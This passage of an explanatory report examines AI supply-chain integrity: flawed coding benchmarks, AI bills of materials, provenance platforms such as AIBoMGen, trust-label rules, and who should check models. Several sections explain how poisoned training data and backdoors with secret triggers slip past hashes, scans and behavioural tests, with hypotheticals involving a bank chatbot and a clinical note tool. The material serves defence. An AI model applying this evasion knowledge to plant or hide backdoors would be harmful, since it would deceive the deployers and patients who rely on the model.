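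OpenAI's use of agents is encouraging, because checking a benchmark by hand is slow and expensive. The agents reported fewer faults overall than the engineers, and their judgements about the kind of fault overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of the cases they flagged. But both groups examined only the 286 tasks the automated filter had picked out, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

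### Code that passes and code that maintainers would accept

Tests can also be too lenient, which matters more to a company buying a coding tool. METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only poor in style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

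Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers did the marking. METR doesn't rule out that the models could do better, since each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a review.

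Some newer benchmarks are designed to measure whether code meets maintainers' standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) marks code against criteria written by experienced maintainers, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. This addresses METR's complaint directly. But the criteria are still an answer key, so someone has to check that they are fair. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so an outside audit would be useful.

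### What buyers need alongside a score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published coding leaderboard include an audit trail. It would contain the results of manual reviews, any unstated requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leaks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. In the example of the two models, the second score would have been 93.0% for A and 91.1% for B, correctly ranking A higher.

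He would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but didn't explain what was in the test or how anyone had vetted it. Secrecy can keep questions out of the training data, where a model could memorise them. But FrontierMath was mostly private and still had errors in 42% of its problems. One compromise would be to let outside reviewers see the questions, as long as they keep them secret and publish only their findings.

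An overall error rate is less useful than a list of the faulty tasks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings on SWE-Bench Pro but not its label for each task. A buyer who reads that about 30% of the tasks are broken knows to be cautious about the scores but can't exclude those tasks and recalculate.

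## Inventories of AI components and the claims inside them

A buyer often finds a model's benchmark scores in its model card, a document that also covers the model's purpose, training data and known limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which answer similar questions about a dataset, such as who collected it, how and why. The maker of the model or dataset usually writes the document, which is meant for people to read.

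An AI bill of materials puts much of the same information into fixed fields, so software can search thousands of models at once. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, first covered ordinary software and later added fields for models and datasets. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that models and data belong in software inventories because AI is software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since listed the minimum elements an AI inventory should include.

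### A sample entry, field by field

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the official manual for the format, uses Alibaba's Qwen-7B as its main example. These are some of the fields it fills in:

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `ef3c5c9…` | Measured: the hub's software computes it from the files and their history |
| Architecture | `QWenLMHeadModel` | Copied from the supplier's configuration file |
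| Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 58.2 | Copied from the supplier's README |
| Manufacturer | Alibaba Cloud | Typed by a person |
| Training approach | Supervised | Typed by a person |
| Confidence interval for the score | 94.28 to 95.72 | Typed by a person |

Only the version would change automatically if someone altered the model's files. The copied values are as reliable as the supplier, and two of the three typed values look wrong.

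A confidence interval should surround the score, but 94.28 to 95.72 is nowhere near 58.2. The guide explains the interval as "95% ±0.72", so its writers seem to have put the confidence level where the score should be. For a test of about 14,000 questions, the interval should be roughly:

58.2 ± 1.96 × √(58.2 × 41.8 ÷ 14,000) ≈ 58.2 ± 0.8

The entry's training approach, "supervised", is also doubtful. The guide defines supervised learning as training on labelled data and has a separate option, "self-supervised", for learning from large amounts of unlabelled data. "Self-supervised" fits better, since the entry describes Qwen-7B as pretrained on web texts and books. A format checker would accept both mistakes, because "supervised" is a permitted value and the interval has a lower and an upper bound.

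### How much Hugging Face models disclose

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used OWASP's free generator, which reads a model's page and files, fills in what it can and scores the result out of 100. The inventories averaged 54.31, and none scored above 68.7.

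The score has five parts, each of which multiplies the share of fields present by a weight. The average model earned:

20 (required fields) + 8 (metadata) + 16.35 (basic facts) + 5.85 (model card) + 6.80 (links) = 57.00

Penalties for missing important fields account for the rest of the difference. Every model earned all 20 points for required fields, but those fields are the format's name and version, a serial number and the document's version. They describe the inventory and would be just as complete for a model with no documentation.

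The fields that a buyer might care about were much emptier:

| Field | Share of inventories that included it |
|---|---|
| Description (any text) | 99.99% |
| Description (meaningful text) | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The generator may have caused some of these gaps. Many model cards discuss intended use, so a figure of exactly zero across nearly 98,000 models suggests that the generator doesn't extract that information. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which different generators often produced different inventories from the same software. The low figures therefore show what a buyer would get from this tool, which may be less than the suppliers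 disclosed.

### How often the entries are true

Erfan and colleagues measured whether a field was filled in. Far fewer people have measured whether the contents are correct, and the best evidence concerns one field, which names the parent model that a new model was made from. *modelDNA* (2026) notes that on Hugging Face this field is optional and often missing, and that nobody verifies it.

*Spanner* (2026) presents a way to estimate how closely two models are related by comparing their weights. Its estimates conflicted with 2 of 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. A few other models had a closer relative than the parent listed. One of these was labelled as a descendant of Qwen3-1.7B-Base but was an exact copy of a model made from Qwen3-1.7B, a different member of the family. The researchers do not call the labels false, and 101 labels are too few to establish an error rate for a hub with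 about three million models.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found no disagreements where a model's configuration file and its README both named a parent model. But the same person or program may well have filled in both files, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### An inventory that the training platform writes

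If suppliers leave fields blank or get them wrong, one solution is to stop asking them. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform that observes each training run and writes the inventory itself. It works like this:

1. An engineer submits a dataset, a model to train and the training settings.
2. A worker program downloads them into an isolated container and trains the model there.
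3. The worker records the settings, the software environment and the results.
4. It hashes every input and output and lists the hashes in a signed in-toto file.
5. It writes a CycloneDX inventory that refers to this file, signs the inventory and uploads everything to storage.

In-toto is a framework for signing a record, called a link, of each step in a supply chain. Each link lists the hashes of the step's inputs, called materials, and its outputs, called products. Someone who receives a trained model can hash it, find that hash among the products and see the dataset's hash among the materials. AIBoMGen lets outsiders check the inventory and its link together, the link alone, one file against the link, or every file in storage.

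Engineers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the inventory. This restriction makes the record more credible but severely limits what they can train. The prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using the software library TensorFlow, so the bank could not have trained its chatbot there.

Other projects allow more freedom by relying on special hardware. Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, made AICert, which uses measurements from a security chip to tie the dataset's hash and the settings to the finished weights. AIBoMGen works on ordinary machines, but everyone has to trust whoever runs the platform and holds its single signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service.

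Writing the inventory added 0.39 seconds to a 13-second training run (about 2.9% of the total) and 0.38 seconds to a 231-second one (about 0.17%). These tests varied how long the model trained, but not how much data the worker had to hash. Hashing requires reading every byte, so a very large dataset would take longer to hash, though probably still only a small fraction of the time needed to train on it.

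The paper provides less evidence on security. According to its abstract, the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts. This is plausible, because comparing hashes is a dependable way to detect changes. But the evaluation addresses the threats through written arguments and doesn't report how many attacks were tried and caught.

### What AIBoMGen still takes on trust

The threat analysis is candid about what could still go wrong:

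| Threat | Main defences | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | Restricted model loading, isolated containers, checks on the dataset's structure | Poisoned data in a valid format; malicious logic hidden in a model |
| Interference with training | Containers with few privileges, no user code | Escape from the container; a flaw that lets someone skip the inventory |
| Changes to the outputs | Hashes, signatures, restricted storage | Anything signed with a stolen platform key |
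| Unauthorised access | Login through Microsoft's Azure | A stolen account, with no alert for suspicious activity |

The first row contains the most important trust assumption. Vandendriessche and colleagues write that "malicious but valid datasets" will evade detection because the system doesn't check the data's quality or intent. It would also miss a backdoor already present in a base model's weights. The platform would hash the model, train it further and sign an accurate record of those steps.

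If a later version of AIBoMGen could train language models and the bank used it, the contractor's invented calls would still get through, as they did with the audit trail, but the bank would have better protection against false entries. The bank's own software wrote the audit trail's entries, so a dishonest employee could have recorded a cleaner dataset than the one in use. AIBoMGen records whatever file it trained on.

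AIBoMGen also uses Trivy to scan its own containers for known vulnerabilities and puts a summary in the inventory. Attackers altered Trivy two months after the paper appeared. The platform runs Trivy in a separate container, which should limit what a compromised version could steal, but the inventory would still include whatever results the scanner produced.

### Refusing artifacts that lack evidence

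An inventory doesn't stop anyone from using a bad component. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model, dataset or package must pass before a company trains on it or deploys it. Suppliers would provide signed claims about how they made the component, including the data, code and settings they used. They would also provide signed claims about its file format, any embedded code, and the results of scans and basic tests. The gate would check the signatures, run its own scans, and then allow, quarantine or block the component.

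In the worked example, a team downloads a model that has no named signer and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so that someone can request the missing information from the supplier or convert the file to a safer format.

Refusing undocumented artifacts would stop many careless suppliers and lazy attackers. It wouldn't stop a supplier whose claims are complete and true but whose data is poisoned, because no required claim covers whether the training examples are correct. Tan and colleagues accept that scanning files can't reliably find backdoors. They suggest monitoring high-risk models as they run, which would catch a model that opens an unexpected network connection but not one that gives bad mortgage advice.

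This design is still a proposal. The paper includes a plan to test it on malicious Hugging Face models and deliberately backdoored ones, but no results. A strict gate might quarantine most public models, given how little Erfan and colleagues found in those models' inventories. Staff under pressure to release a product would then ask for exceptions, and Tan and colleagues sensibly plan to measure how often that happens.

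### Marking facts as declared, inferred or unresolved

The sample entry for Qwen-7B gives measured, copied and typed values in the same format, with nothing to tell them apart. Google's k8s-aibom adds labels that distinguish some of its sources. Messenger (2026), in *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE*, announced it as free software for Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run programs across many machines. It looks for AI that is already running, including systems that nobody registered, and gives each finding one of three labels:

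- **Declared:** an engineer named the model in the settings, for example as `meta-llama/Llama-2-7b`.
- **Inferred:** the tool recognised the software from clues such as the name of its container image.
- **Unresolved:** the tool can tell that AI is running but can't establish exactly which model or version.

"Unresolved" is the most useful of these because it shows a security team a gap they can investigate. "Declared" is easier to misread. It records what the engineer asked for, but a model's name doesn't guarantee which files arrive, as the researchers who took over abandoned Hugging Face usernames showed.

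Messenger's claim that the labels establish "an unassailable chain of trust" is too strong. The tool can store each inventory so that nobody can overwrite it, but this also preserves any incorrect declarations. The software is available, but Messenger gives no figures on how often its inferences are correct.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, describes the same three labels and adds a fourth, "verified", in his own design. He also limits what each source of evidence can prove:

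accepted properties = properties the evidence claims ∩ properties its source is allowed to establish

The symbol ∩ means that a property must be on both lists. A hashing tool could establish that two files match, but the system would reject the tool's output as evidence that the bank's transcripts were genuine. Likewise, an inventory couldn't establish that a system meets its requirements "merely by listing components". This rule addresses the misunderstanding in most of the cases so far. Koch has tested only whether his software applies its rules correctly in prepared scenarios. People still have to decide what each source may establish.

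### When an old test result still counts

Inventories often include test results, which can go out of date when someone changes the system. The evidence records in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* tie each result to its declared inputs, the deployment and the rules for the test. A release gate may accept an old result only if these are unchanged, an authorised party signed it, the test passed and the result has not expired.

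The researchers built a gate that enforces these conditions and tested it against nine kinds of manipulation or error, such as editing a failed result or reusing a result from a different deployment. It stopped eight. A gate that checked only for signed, passing results under the current policy stopped three, and a gate that released anything that had passed its scheduled tests stopped one.

The ninth case defeated all three gates. A fairness test depended on a file that defined the groups of people to compare, but nobody had declared that file as an input. When the file changed, every declared hash still matched, so the old result still looked valid. Reuse is safe only if:

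everything that can change the result ⊆ the declared inputs

To find out how often this condition fails, the researchers replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that skips steps whose declared inputs haven't changed:

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps that DVC's rule avoided rerunning | 83.4% |
| Commits that reused at least one outdated step | 3.3% |
| Projects affected at least once | 31% |
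| Reused evaluation steps that were outdated | 4.9% |
| Reused data-preparation steps that were outdated | 2.0% |

Evaluation steps, which produce the evidence that people rely on, were the most likely to be out of date. Most of the changes were harmless, but the researchers checked 40 cases by hand and judged that the change had plausibly altered the output in 14. This suggests that about 1.2% of commits reused an outdated result that mattered.

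One affected project was the model that Cook County, Illinois, uses to estimate home values for tax purposes. In January 2024, its developers fixed a line in the script that calculates how fairly the model treats different properties. The line had capped estimated values at 1 when it should have kept them from falling below 1. Because the developers hadn't declared the script as an input, DVC would have kept the old fairness statistics. In the replay, 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024 reused something outdated. The developers then declared their scripts, and none of the next 141 commits reused anything outdated.

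When the researchers automatically added every piece of local code that a step imports to its list of inputs, reuse of outdated results fell from 3.3% of commits to 0.4%, and the share of steps that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Rerunning a random 10% of reused steps and fixing each gap this exposed in the lists cut affected commits by at most 22%, because new files kept introducing gaps.

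This is the best tested of the three designs, although many public DVC projects are coursework or hobbies, and companies may declare their inputs either more or less carefully. The gate also checks only whether a result is current. A benchmark with a wrong answer key would give the same wrong result every time, and the gate would correctly accept that result as current.

### Finding every system built on a poisoned dataset

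The main objection to inventories is that a buyer who sees a valid, signed document with every required field filled in can wrongly assume that somebody has checked the components. Erfan and colleagues warn users not to treat an inventory's existence as evidence that it is complete. Even a complete inventory can list a poisoned dataset.

Supporters can reply that an inventory is most useful after someone finds a fault. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention a Stanford investigation that found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public image dataset. After such a discovery, every company needs to know whether any of its models were trained on that data. Without records, it has to ask each supplier and rely on people's memories.

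Suppose a curator announces that one version of a public dataset contains a few hundred poisoned examples. A company with good inventories could respond in four steps:

1. Search for the dataset's hash or version identifier and list every model trained on it.
2. Search for models that name any of those as an ancestor, and repeat until no new ones appear. CycloneDX has a "pedigree" field for this.
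3. Look up where the affected models are running.
4. Withdraw, retrain or test each one.

Searching by name would be less reliable. In one of the CycloneDX guide's examples, two different datasets have the name "UltraFeed-back dataset", and only their identifiers distinguish them. But searching by hash finds only exact copies, so it would miss a dataset if the supplier had removed one row before training. For a list of web addresses like LAION-400M, the inventory would also need a hash of the images that each company downloaded.

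Missing entries are a bigger problem. If 1,000 public models had trained on the poisoned data and named their datasets as often as the average model in the study by Erfan and colleagues, the first search would find about 390 of them. Later generations are harder to find because every link has to be on record:

share found = d × pⁿ

If the original model has a 39% chance of naming the dataset, and we assume each later model has an 80% chance of naming its parent, the search would find 31% of models one generation down and 25% of those two down. AIBoMGen could raise the first figure to nearly 100% for models trained on AIBoMGen, but linking its inventories into a chain is still future work.

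When a search misses this much, a company that gets no matches may wrongly conclude that it isn't affected. Labels like those in k8s-aibom would help. If the result were "No matches, and 40 systems unresolved", the security team would know to investigate those 40 before ruling out a problem.

Companies can also look for undocumented relationships between models. *modelDNA* describes a method that samples 100–300 MB from a model with seven billion parameters and compares it with samples from other models. The method can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. It could find undocumented descendants of a poisoned model, but not models trained from scratch on the same dataset. To find those, a company still depends on someone having recorded which dataset they were trained on.

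On balance, the case for recall is stronger than the objection, provided that buyers don't treat the inventory as a safety certificate.

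## How the errors spread: the cases compared

The table takes one example from each of the seven cases.

| Case | Where the fault entered | What the tool recorded | Trust assumption that failed | Deliberate? | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack packages | A cache that the release job shared with a job open to strangers | Valid proof of origin | Only TanStack's own code ran in the release job | Yes | Researchers who looked inside the packages |
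| Trivy | Altered releases of the scanner | A normal scan | The scanner was safe to run | Yes | Unusual scripts on machines that ran it |
| Mir2k's model files | Unread bytes after the weights, and later the chat template | No warning | The hub's scans covered every part that could do harm | Yes | An outside scan that read those parts |
| Web training data | Pages that site owners filled with errors | Intact copies that passed the filters | Well-formed text is accurate | Yes | People who checked the facts by hand |
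| Number lists for fine-tuning | The instructions given to the model that wrote them | Ordinary numbers, with nothing to flag | Harmless-looking files make a harmless mixture | Yes, in an experiment | Questions that included the trigger |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests written for one particular fix | Accurate counts of passes | The tests accept any correct fix | No | Engineers who reviewed tasks that a model kept failing |
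| Sample inventory for Qwen-7B | Values that someone typed | A validly formatted entry | Someone had checked that the values made sense | Apparently not | Comparing the score with its confidence interval |

The tool that produced the record did not find the fault in any row of the table. Honest errors can last longer than attacks. Outsiders noticed the TanStack malware within about half an hour, whereas developers relied on SWE-bench Verified from 2024 until OpenAI's audit in 2026. People can notice what malware does on a computer, but a wrong answer key produces no such activity. Somebody eventually found all of these faults, so the cases don't show how often such tools fail or how many faults remain hidden.

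### Five ways for a fault to spread

Faults can spread in several ways, which need different remedies. They can spread through copying, stolen credentials, or changes made after a check. They can also spread when people treat an old "vetted" label as a new check, or combine parts that had each been approved.

Errors that spread by copying are the easiest to measure. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found that people had fine-tuned 136 of these into 419 new models, which had 22,963 downloads between them. The original models' flags did not carry over, and only 43 of the 419 had a flag of their own. Some of the others may be safe, but some had never been scanned. One popular flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, had 24 descendants. Four had switched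 to the safer Safetensors format and the rest had kept the older one. Most of the 24 had no scan results.

A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is one Hugging Face uses for testing. On the other hand, Nguyen and colleagues probably missed some descendants, because they traced them through the optional field that names a parent model.

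Deleting the original doesn't delete its copies, as Cornelißen points out about Mir2k's models. TanStack's postmortem, which traeai reproduces, leaves a similar question open. Part of the malware was in the attacker's copy of TanStack's repository, and GitHub made it available under the original repository's address. If other people's copies also contain the malware, any one of them could keep it available at that address.

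Stolen credentials can spread a fault to projects that contain nothing from the infected one. LiteLLM's malicious releases didn't need to contain any Trivy code. An ordinary bill of materials lists what goes into a package, not every program that could read its publishing password, so searching these lists for Trivy could have missed LiteLLM. The remedy is to cancel the credentials quickly. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* puts one affected TanStack package at more than 12.7 million downloads a week, or about 1,260 a minute. The postmortem doesn't establish how many people downloaded the malicious versions.

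Sometimes a check is sound but the artifact changes afterwards. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Mir2k's change of templates is one example, and expired domains and abandoned usernames make the same problem possible. Comparing hashes before each use would reveal the change if the hashes covered everything that could affect the verdict. In Cook County's tax model, the hashes would not have covered a script that nobody had declared.

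A "vetted" label can mislead even if the artifact never changes. One team reviews a dataset and marks it as vetted, then each later team copies the label into its own record. Comparing hashes won't reveal the copying, because every team has the same file. A later reader needs a description of the original test and a way to tell whether anyone has run another.

Developers don't seem to make up for this by checking models themselves. Nguyen and colleagues analysed code from 817 projects that referred to flagged models. They found no recurring pattern that verified a model's origin or removed dangerous contents. This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon in this code. However, because they looked for frequent patterns, they could have missed a few careful projects. They also couldn't detect checks that a company runs before a model reaches its code.

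Combinations are harder to catch because every separate approval can be correct, so someone has to test the parts together. Mir2k's hidden program and later template could do damage only together. Düzgün notes that researchers had already demonstrated each half in the lab, but he found no earlier public report of this combination. The TanStack postmortem gives a similar explanation for its three weaknesses. Each let the attacker cross a boundary that had to be secure for the other two to be safe. With the number lists, even clean data made the poison more effective.

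### The low-water-mark rule

In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation proposed several rules to stop unreliable information from corrupting reliable information on military computers. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program that reads a less trusted file drops to that file's level. It then can't modify anything at a higher level. For AI artifacts, the same idea gives:

L(output) ≤ min(L(input₁), L(input₂), …)

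L is the level of trust, and "min" means the lowest value in the list. An output is therefore no more trusted than its least trusted input. Suppose the bank uses three levels:

- 2: the bank has tested the artifact for the property that matters.
- 1: the supplier has provided evidence of its own test.
- 0: there is no evidence of a relevant test.

The chatbot's supply chain might then look like this:

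```
web corpus (1) --------+
                       +--> base model (1) ------+
training library (2) --+                         +--> fine-tuned model (0) --> chatbot (0)
                           call transcripts (0) -+
```

The base model can reach min(1, 2) = 1. The fine-tuned model can reach only min(1, 0) = 0, because nobody has tested the transcripts, and the chatbot inherits that zero. If the bank compared the transcripts with its phone records and confirmed that the calls took place as described, it could raise the transcripts to 2. The fine-tuned model could then reach min(1, 2) = 1. Further tests of the transcripts wouldn't raise it higher, because the base model would then be the limit. The graph helps the bank decide what to test next.

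The graph also needs an arrow from every program that can change an artifact or use its publishing credentials. In March 2026, a graph of LiteLLM's ingredients alone could have looked fine. Adding an arrow from Trivy, which LiteLLM installed without checking its hash, would have put LiteLLM's releases at level 0 even before the attack. That rating would have shown only that LiteLLM relied on a program it hadn't checked, not that anything was wrong.

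Designers of AI agents use the same rule. In *Kairos* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, combining a trusted value with an untrusted one produces an untrusted value. A policy has to assign the starting labels in advance, and the rule depends on those labels being correct. If the bank wrongly gave the poisoned transcripts a 2, the rule would not correct the error.

The "≤" sign matters because an output can be worse than all its inputs. Each set of number lists could have scored a 2, yet together they produced a backdoor. A careful team would therefore keep every new mixture at 0 until someone had tested it.

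### When everything becomes untrusted

The obvious objection is that, under this rule, labels can only fall. Suppose each input to a product has a 99% chance of being trusted, independently of the others. The chance that the product can be trusted is then:

100 inputs: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

500 inputs: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If a language model is trained on an unreviewed web crawl, the model and everything people build on it will start with the lowest integrity label. A label that nearly everything shares doesn't help people choose between products. Biba recognised this problem himself. An older rule for secret documents has the same problem in reverse, since someone who consults a dictionary while writing a secret report can end up making the dictionary secret. *Trident* (2026), a security design for AI agents, calls the problem "label creep".

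The usual reply is that a real test may raise a label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small formal language for describing AI agents, with an instruction called `endorse` for this purpose. The instruction changes the label but not the value, so using it without a test would make bad data look trustworthy. It has no effect when untrusted data controls whether the program reaches it. The bank could apply the same principle to its reviews. If the contractor chose which 50 transcripts the reviewers read, a good result shouldn't raise the label of the whole file.

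A test should also raise an artifact's label only for the property tested. Converting a model to Safetensors makes its weights safer to open but doesn't make its answers more trustworthy. An artifact therefore needs a label for each property, and the minimum must be calculated separately for each one.

People can also use an untrusted artifact without raising its label if they limit what it can do. In an example from *Trident*, an AI model reads the amount due from an invoice. The amount remains untrusted, but the payment rule accepts it up to a fixed cap. The bank could similarly let an untested chatbot give branch opening hours but require staff to approve any mortgage recommendation.

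Biba also described a version of his rule that blocks nothing and only tracks the lowest level of information that could have affected each file. This version would suit an inventory, because buyers could see how far each component had been tested and decide for themselves what to use it for.

### Two passes from one check

Raising a label after every check is reasonable only if the checks are real. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 artifacts are poisoned, and a check catches 80% of the poisoned ones without rejecting any sound ones. Then 200 poisoned artifacts pass the first check.

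If a second team runs an independent check that is just as good, it catches 160 of the remaining 200 and lets 40 through. If the second team only reads the first team's verdict, it lets all 200 through:

Independent checks: 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 0.04% of all artifacts

Copied verdict: 0.01 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.002, or 0.2% of all artifacts

In both cases, the record shows two passes for every artifact released. A buyer who wrongly assumed that the checks were independent would underestimate the number of poisoned artifacts by a factor of five. The error grows with each copied verdict:

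| Passes on record | Poisoned artifacts released per 100,000, independent checks | Same, if later teams copy the first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 200 |
| 3 | 8 | 200 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 200 |

Many pairs of checks fall somewhere in between, for example because two teams use the same scanner but read its results differently. If each check misses a fraction m of the poisoned artifacts, then:

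share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' mistakes, which is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always miss the same artifacts. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, 12% of the poisoned artifacts get past both checks, so 0.12% of all artifacts are poisoned and undetected, three times the figure for independent checks.

Two checks can depend on each other in ways that aren't obvious. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, and users verify them with its public key, which they can fetch from a fixed commit, as LiteLLM recommends, or from the release's tag. LiteLLM protects its tags, but intruders who could both publish an image and move its tag, as the attackers moved Trivy's, could supply a bad image with a matching key. The signature would then appear to confirm the release, even though the image and the key both depended on the same compromised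 account. Users who fetched the key from the fixed commit would see the check fail.

### What different tests can reveal

Two teams can work separately and still miss the same faults. Suppose reviewers can see a fault in 800 of the 1,000 poisoned artifacts but not in the other 200. Every reviewer then catches 80%, but a second reviewer finds nothing new. The result is again 0.2%, although nobody copied a verdict. The second team would have to run a different kind of test to find any of the remaining 200.

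Many of the faults in the seven cases were visible on inspection, including those in TanStack's packages, Mir2k's templates and SWE-bench Verified's tests. Finding them took time and some expertise, but mainly required someone to open the right file.

Other faults show only in a model's behaviour, such as PoisonGPT's false answer or a preference picked up from lists of numbers. A tester can find them only by asking about the right subject, which the medical exams mostly did not cover.

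No known test can rule out a backdoor whose trigger is secret. A tester who knows the trigger can confirm the backdoor with a few questions. Otherwise the tester has to guess, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Longer triggers, or ones that depend on the context, would be even harder to find. A tester might guess the trigger by luck, but a clean result would provide little evidence about the phrases nobody tried.

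For this kind of fault, testing the finished model isn't enough to justify a high label. The bank would also need evidence about how the supplier made the model and what data went into it. If it can't get that evidence, it can still limit what the chatbot does without a person's approval.

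## Who should have the duty to check

Several parties could have the duty to check, and each can point to another that seems better able to do it. A buyer can ask how a supplier made a model, but only the supplier, or someone with access to its data and staff, can produce the evidence.

Ojewale and colleagues describe a case where this matters. A health system deploys NoteAssist, which drafts doctors' visit notes and suggests follow-up care. A vendor had fine-tuned it from a base model on notes with patients' identities removed, and a hospital committee had approved it after reading reports on its quality and safety. Months later, the patient safety office finds a cluster of patients whose abnormal results were followed up late. Doctors had used NoteAssist for many of these patients' visits.

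The scenario doesn't say what caused the fault. Suppose the vendor started from a public base model, and somebody had poisoned the web pages that model was trained on. As a result, NoteAssist leaves out the follow-up whenever a note contains a certain phrase. The base model's published hash was correct, the vendor's training notes were clean, and the committee read accurate reports. Nobody had tested for this fault or was clearly responsible for doing so.

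### How the duty gets lost between suppliers

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees generally accepted that AI systems could do harm, but usually thought someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

One engineer near the top of the chain compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines and has a customer who turns the pipe into gun barrels. Another, in the middle, built translation demos from an existing open-source framework. He said "we are not taking the full responsibility for the framework itself", expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed the final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. Near the bottom, a technical lead was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.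 He ran his product on another company's platform even though he distrusted that company.

Teams passed on paperwork in the same way. One team assigned its first model card to a contractor, and a contractor on another team complained about having to do the ethics tasks that its permanent staff had left undone. A student building cancer-detection software couldn't judge the limits of his X-ray data because he didn't know how the machine produced the images. An inventory field may therefore be blank or wrong because the person filling it in didn't have the information.

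Widder and Nafus's study was small. They recruited partly through their own contacts, and all but one of the participants were men. They asked about harm in general rather than poisoned data, and relied on what people said without observing what they did. But the answers are consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that public code projects using flagged models had no common habit of checking them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites these interviews and still describes the problem in much the same terms.

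There were exceptions. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to adapt its face-detection models for face recognition, and one company cancelled a contract after the press reported how a customer was using its software. People seem more willing to accept a duty when a customer or their own reputation is at stake.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains why even a willing company may struggle to check its AI systems. Each company has an "accountability horizon": it knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that. The hospital knows the vendor and perhaps the name of the base model, but not the web pages used to train it. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how a system was made and how people use it, and often nobody knows both.

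*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or that the risk may appear only when someone combines several suppliers' parts. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

Contracts don't necessarily solve this. Cobbe and colleagues argue from law and economics that a large provider depends little on any one customer, so it can offer standard terms that disclaim responsibility, and a small customer has to accept them or go elsewhere. They don't measure how often this happens, and they offer no specific remedy, so the question of who should check remains open.

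### The producer, who knows most

The base model's producer chose the web pages, wrote the filters and holds the training logs. Only the producer can act before training, and one good check at that stage protects everyone who later uses the model or builds on it.

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, supplied a general argument for this kind of answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed putting the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to do so. Suppose 500 organisations deploy a model that has a 1% chance of being poisoned. If it is, each loses $1 million on average. A test catches 60% of faults and costs $1 million for the producer or $20,000 for each deployer:

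| Who tests | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The producer, once | $1 million | 0.01 × 0.6 × $500 million = $3 million | $2 million |
| All 500 deployers | $10 million | $3 million | −$7 million |

The tests are equally good, but the deployers pay for the same work 500 times. A deployer with more at stake might still want its own test. If a missed fault would cost a hospital $20 million, its $20,000 test would avoid an expected loss of $120,000.

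Secret triggers change this calculation. If a test finds only 1% of them, the expected saving falls to $50,000 for the producer and $2,000 for the hospital, so neither test is worth its cost. There may then be cheaper ways to avoid the harm than testing the model. For example, the producer could leave out recently added web comments, and the hospital could limit what NoteAssist does.

The main objection to relying on the producer is that it may be unable or unwilling to check. It took its data from strangers and can't read it all. A volunteer who gives a model away has no income to pay for checks, and might stop publishing if the law required them. The producer's assurance is also worthless if it planted a backdoor itself.

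### The hub, which sees everything pass

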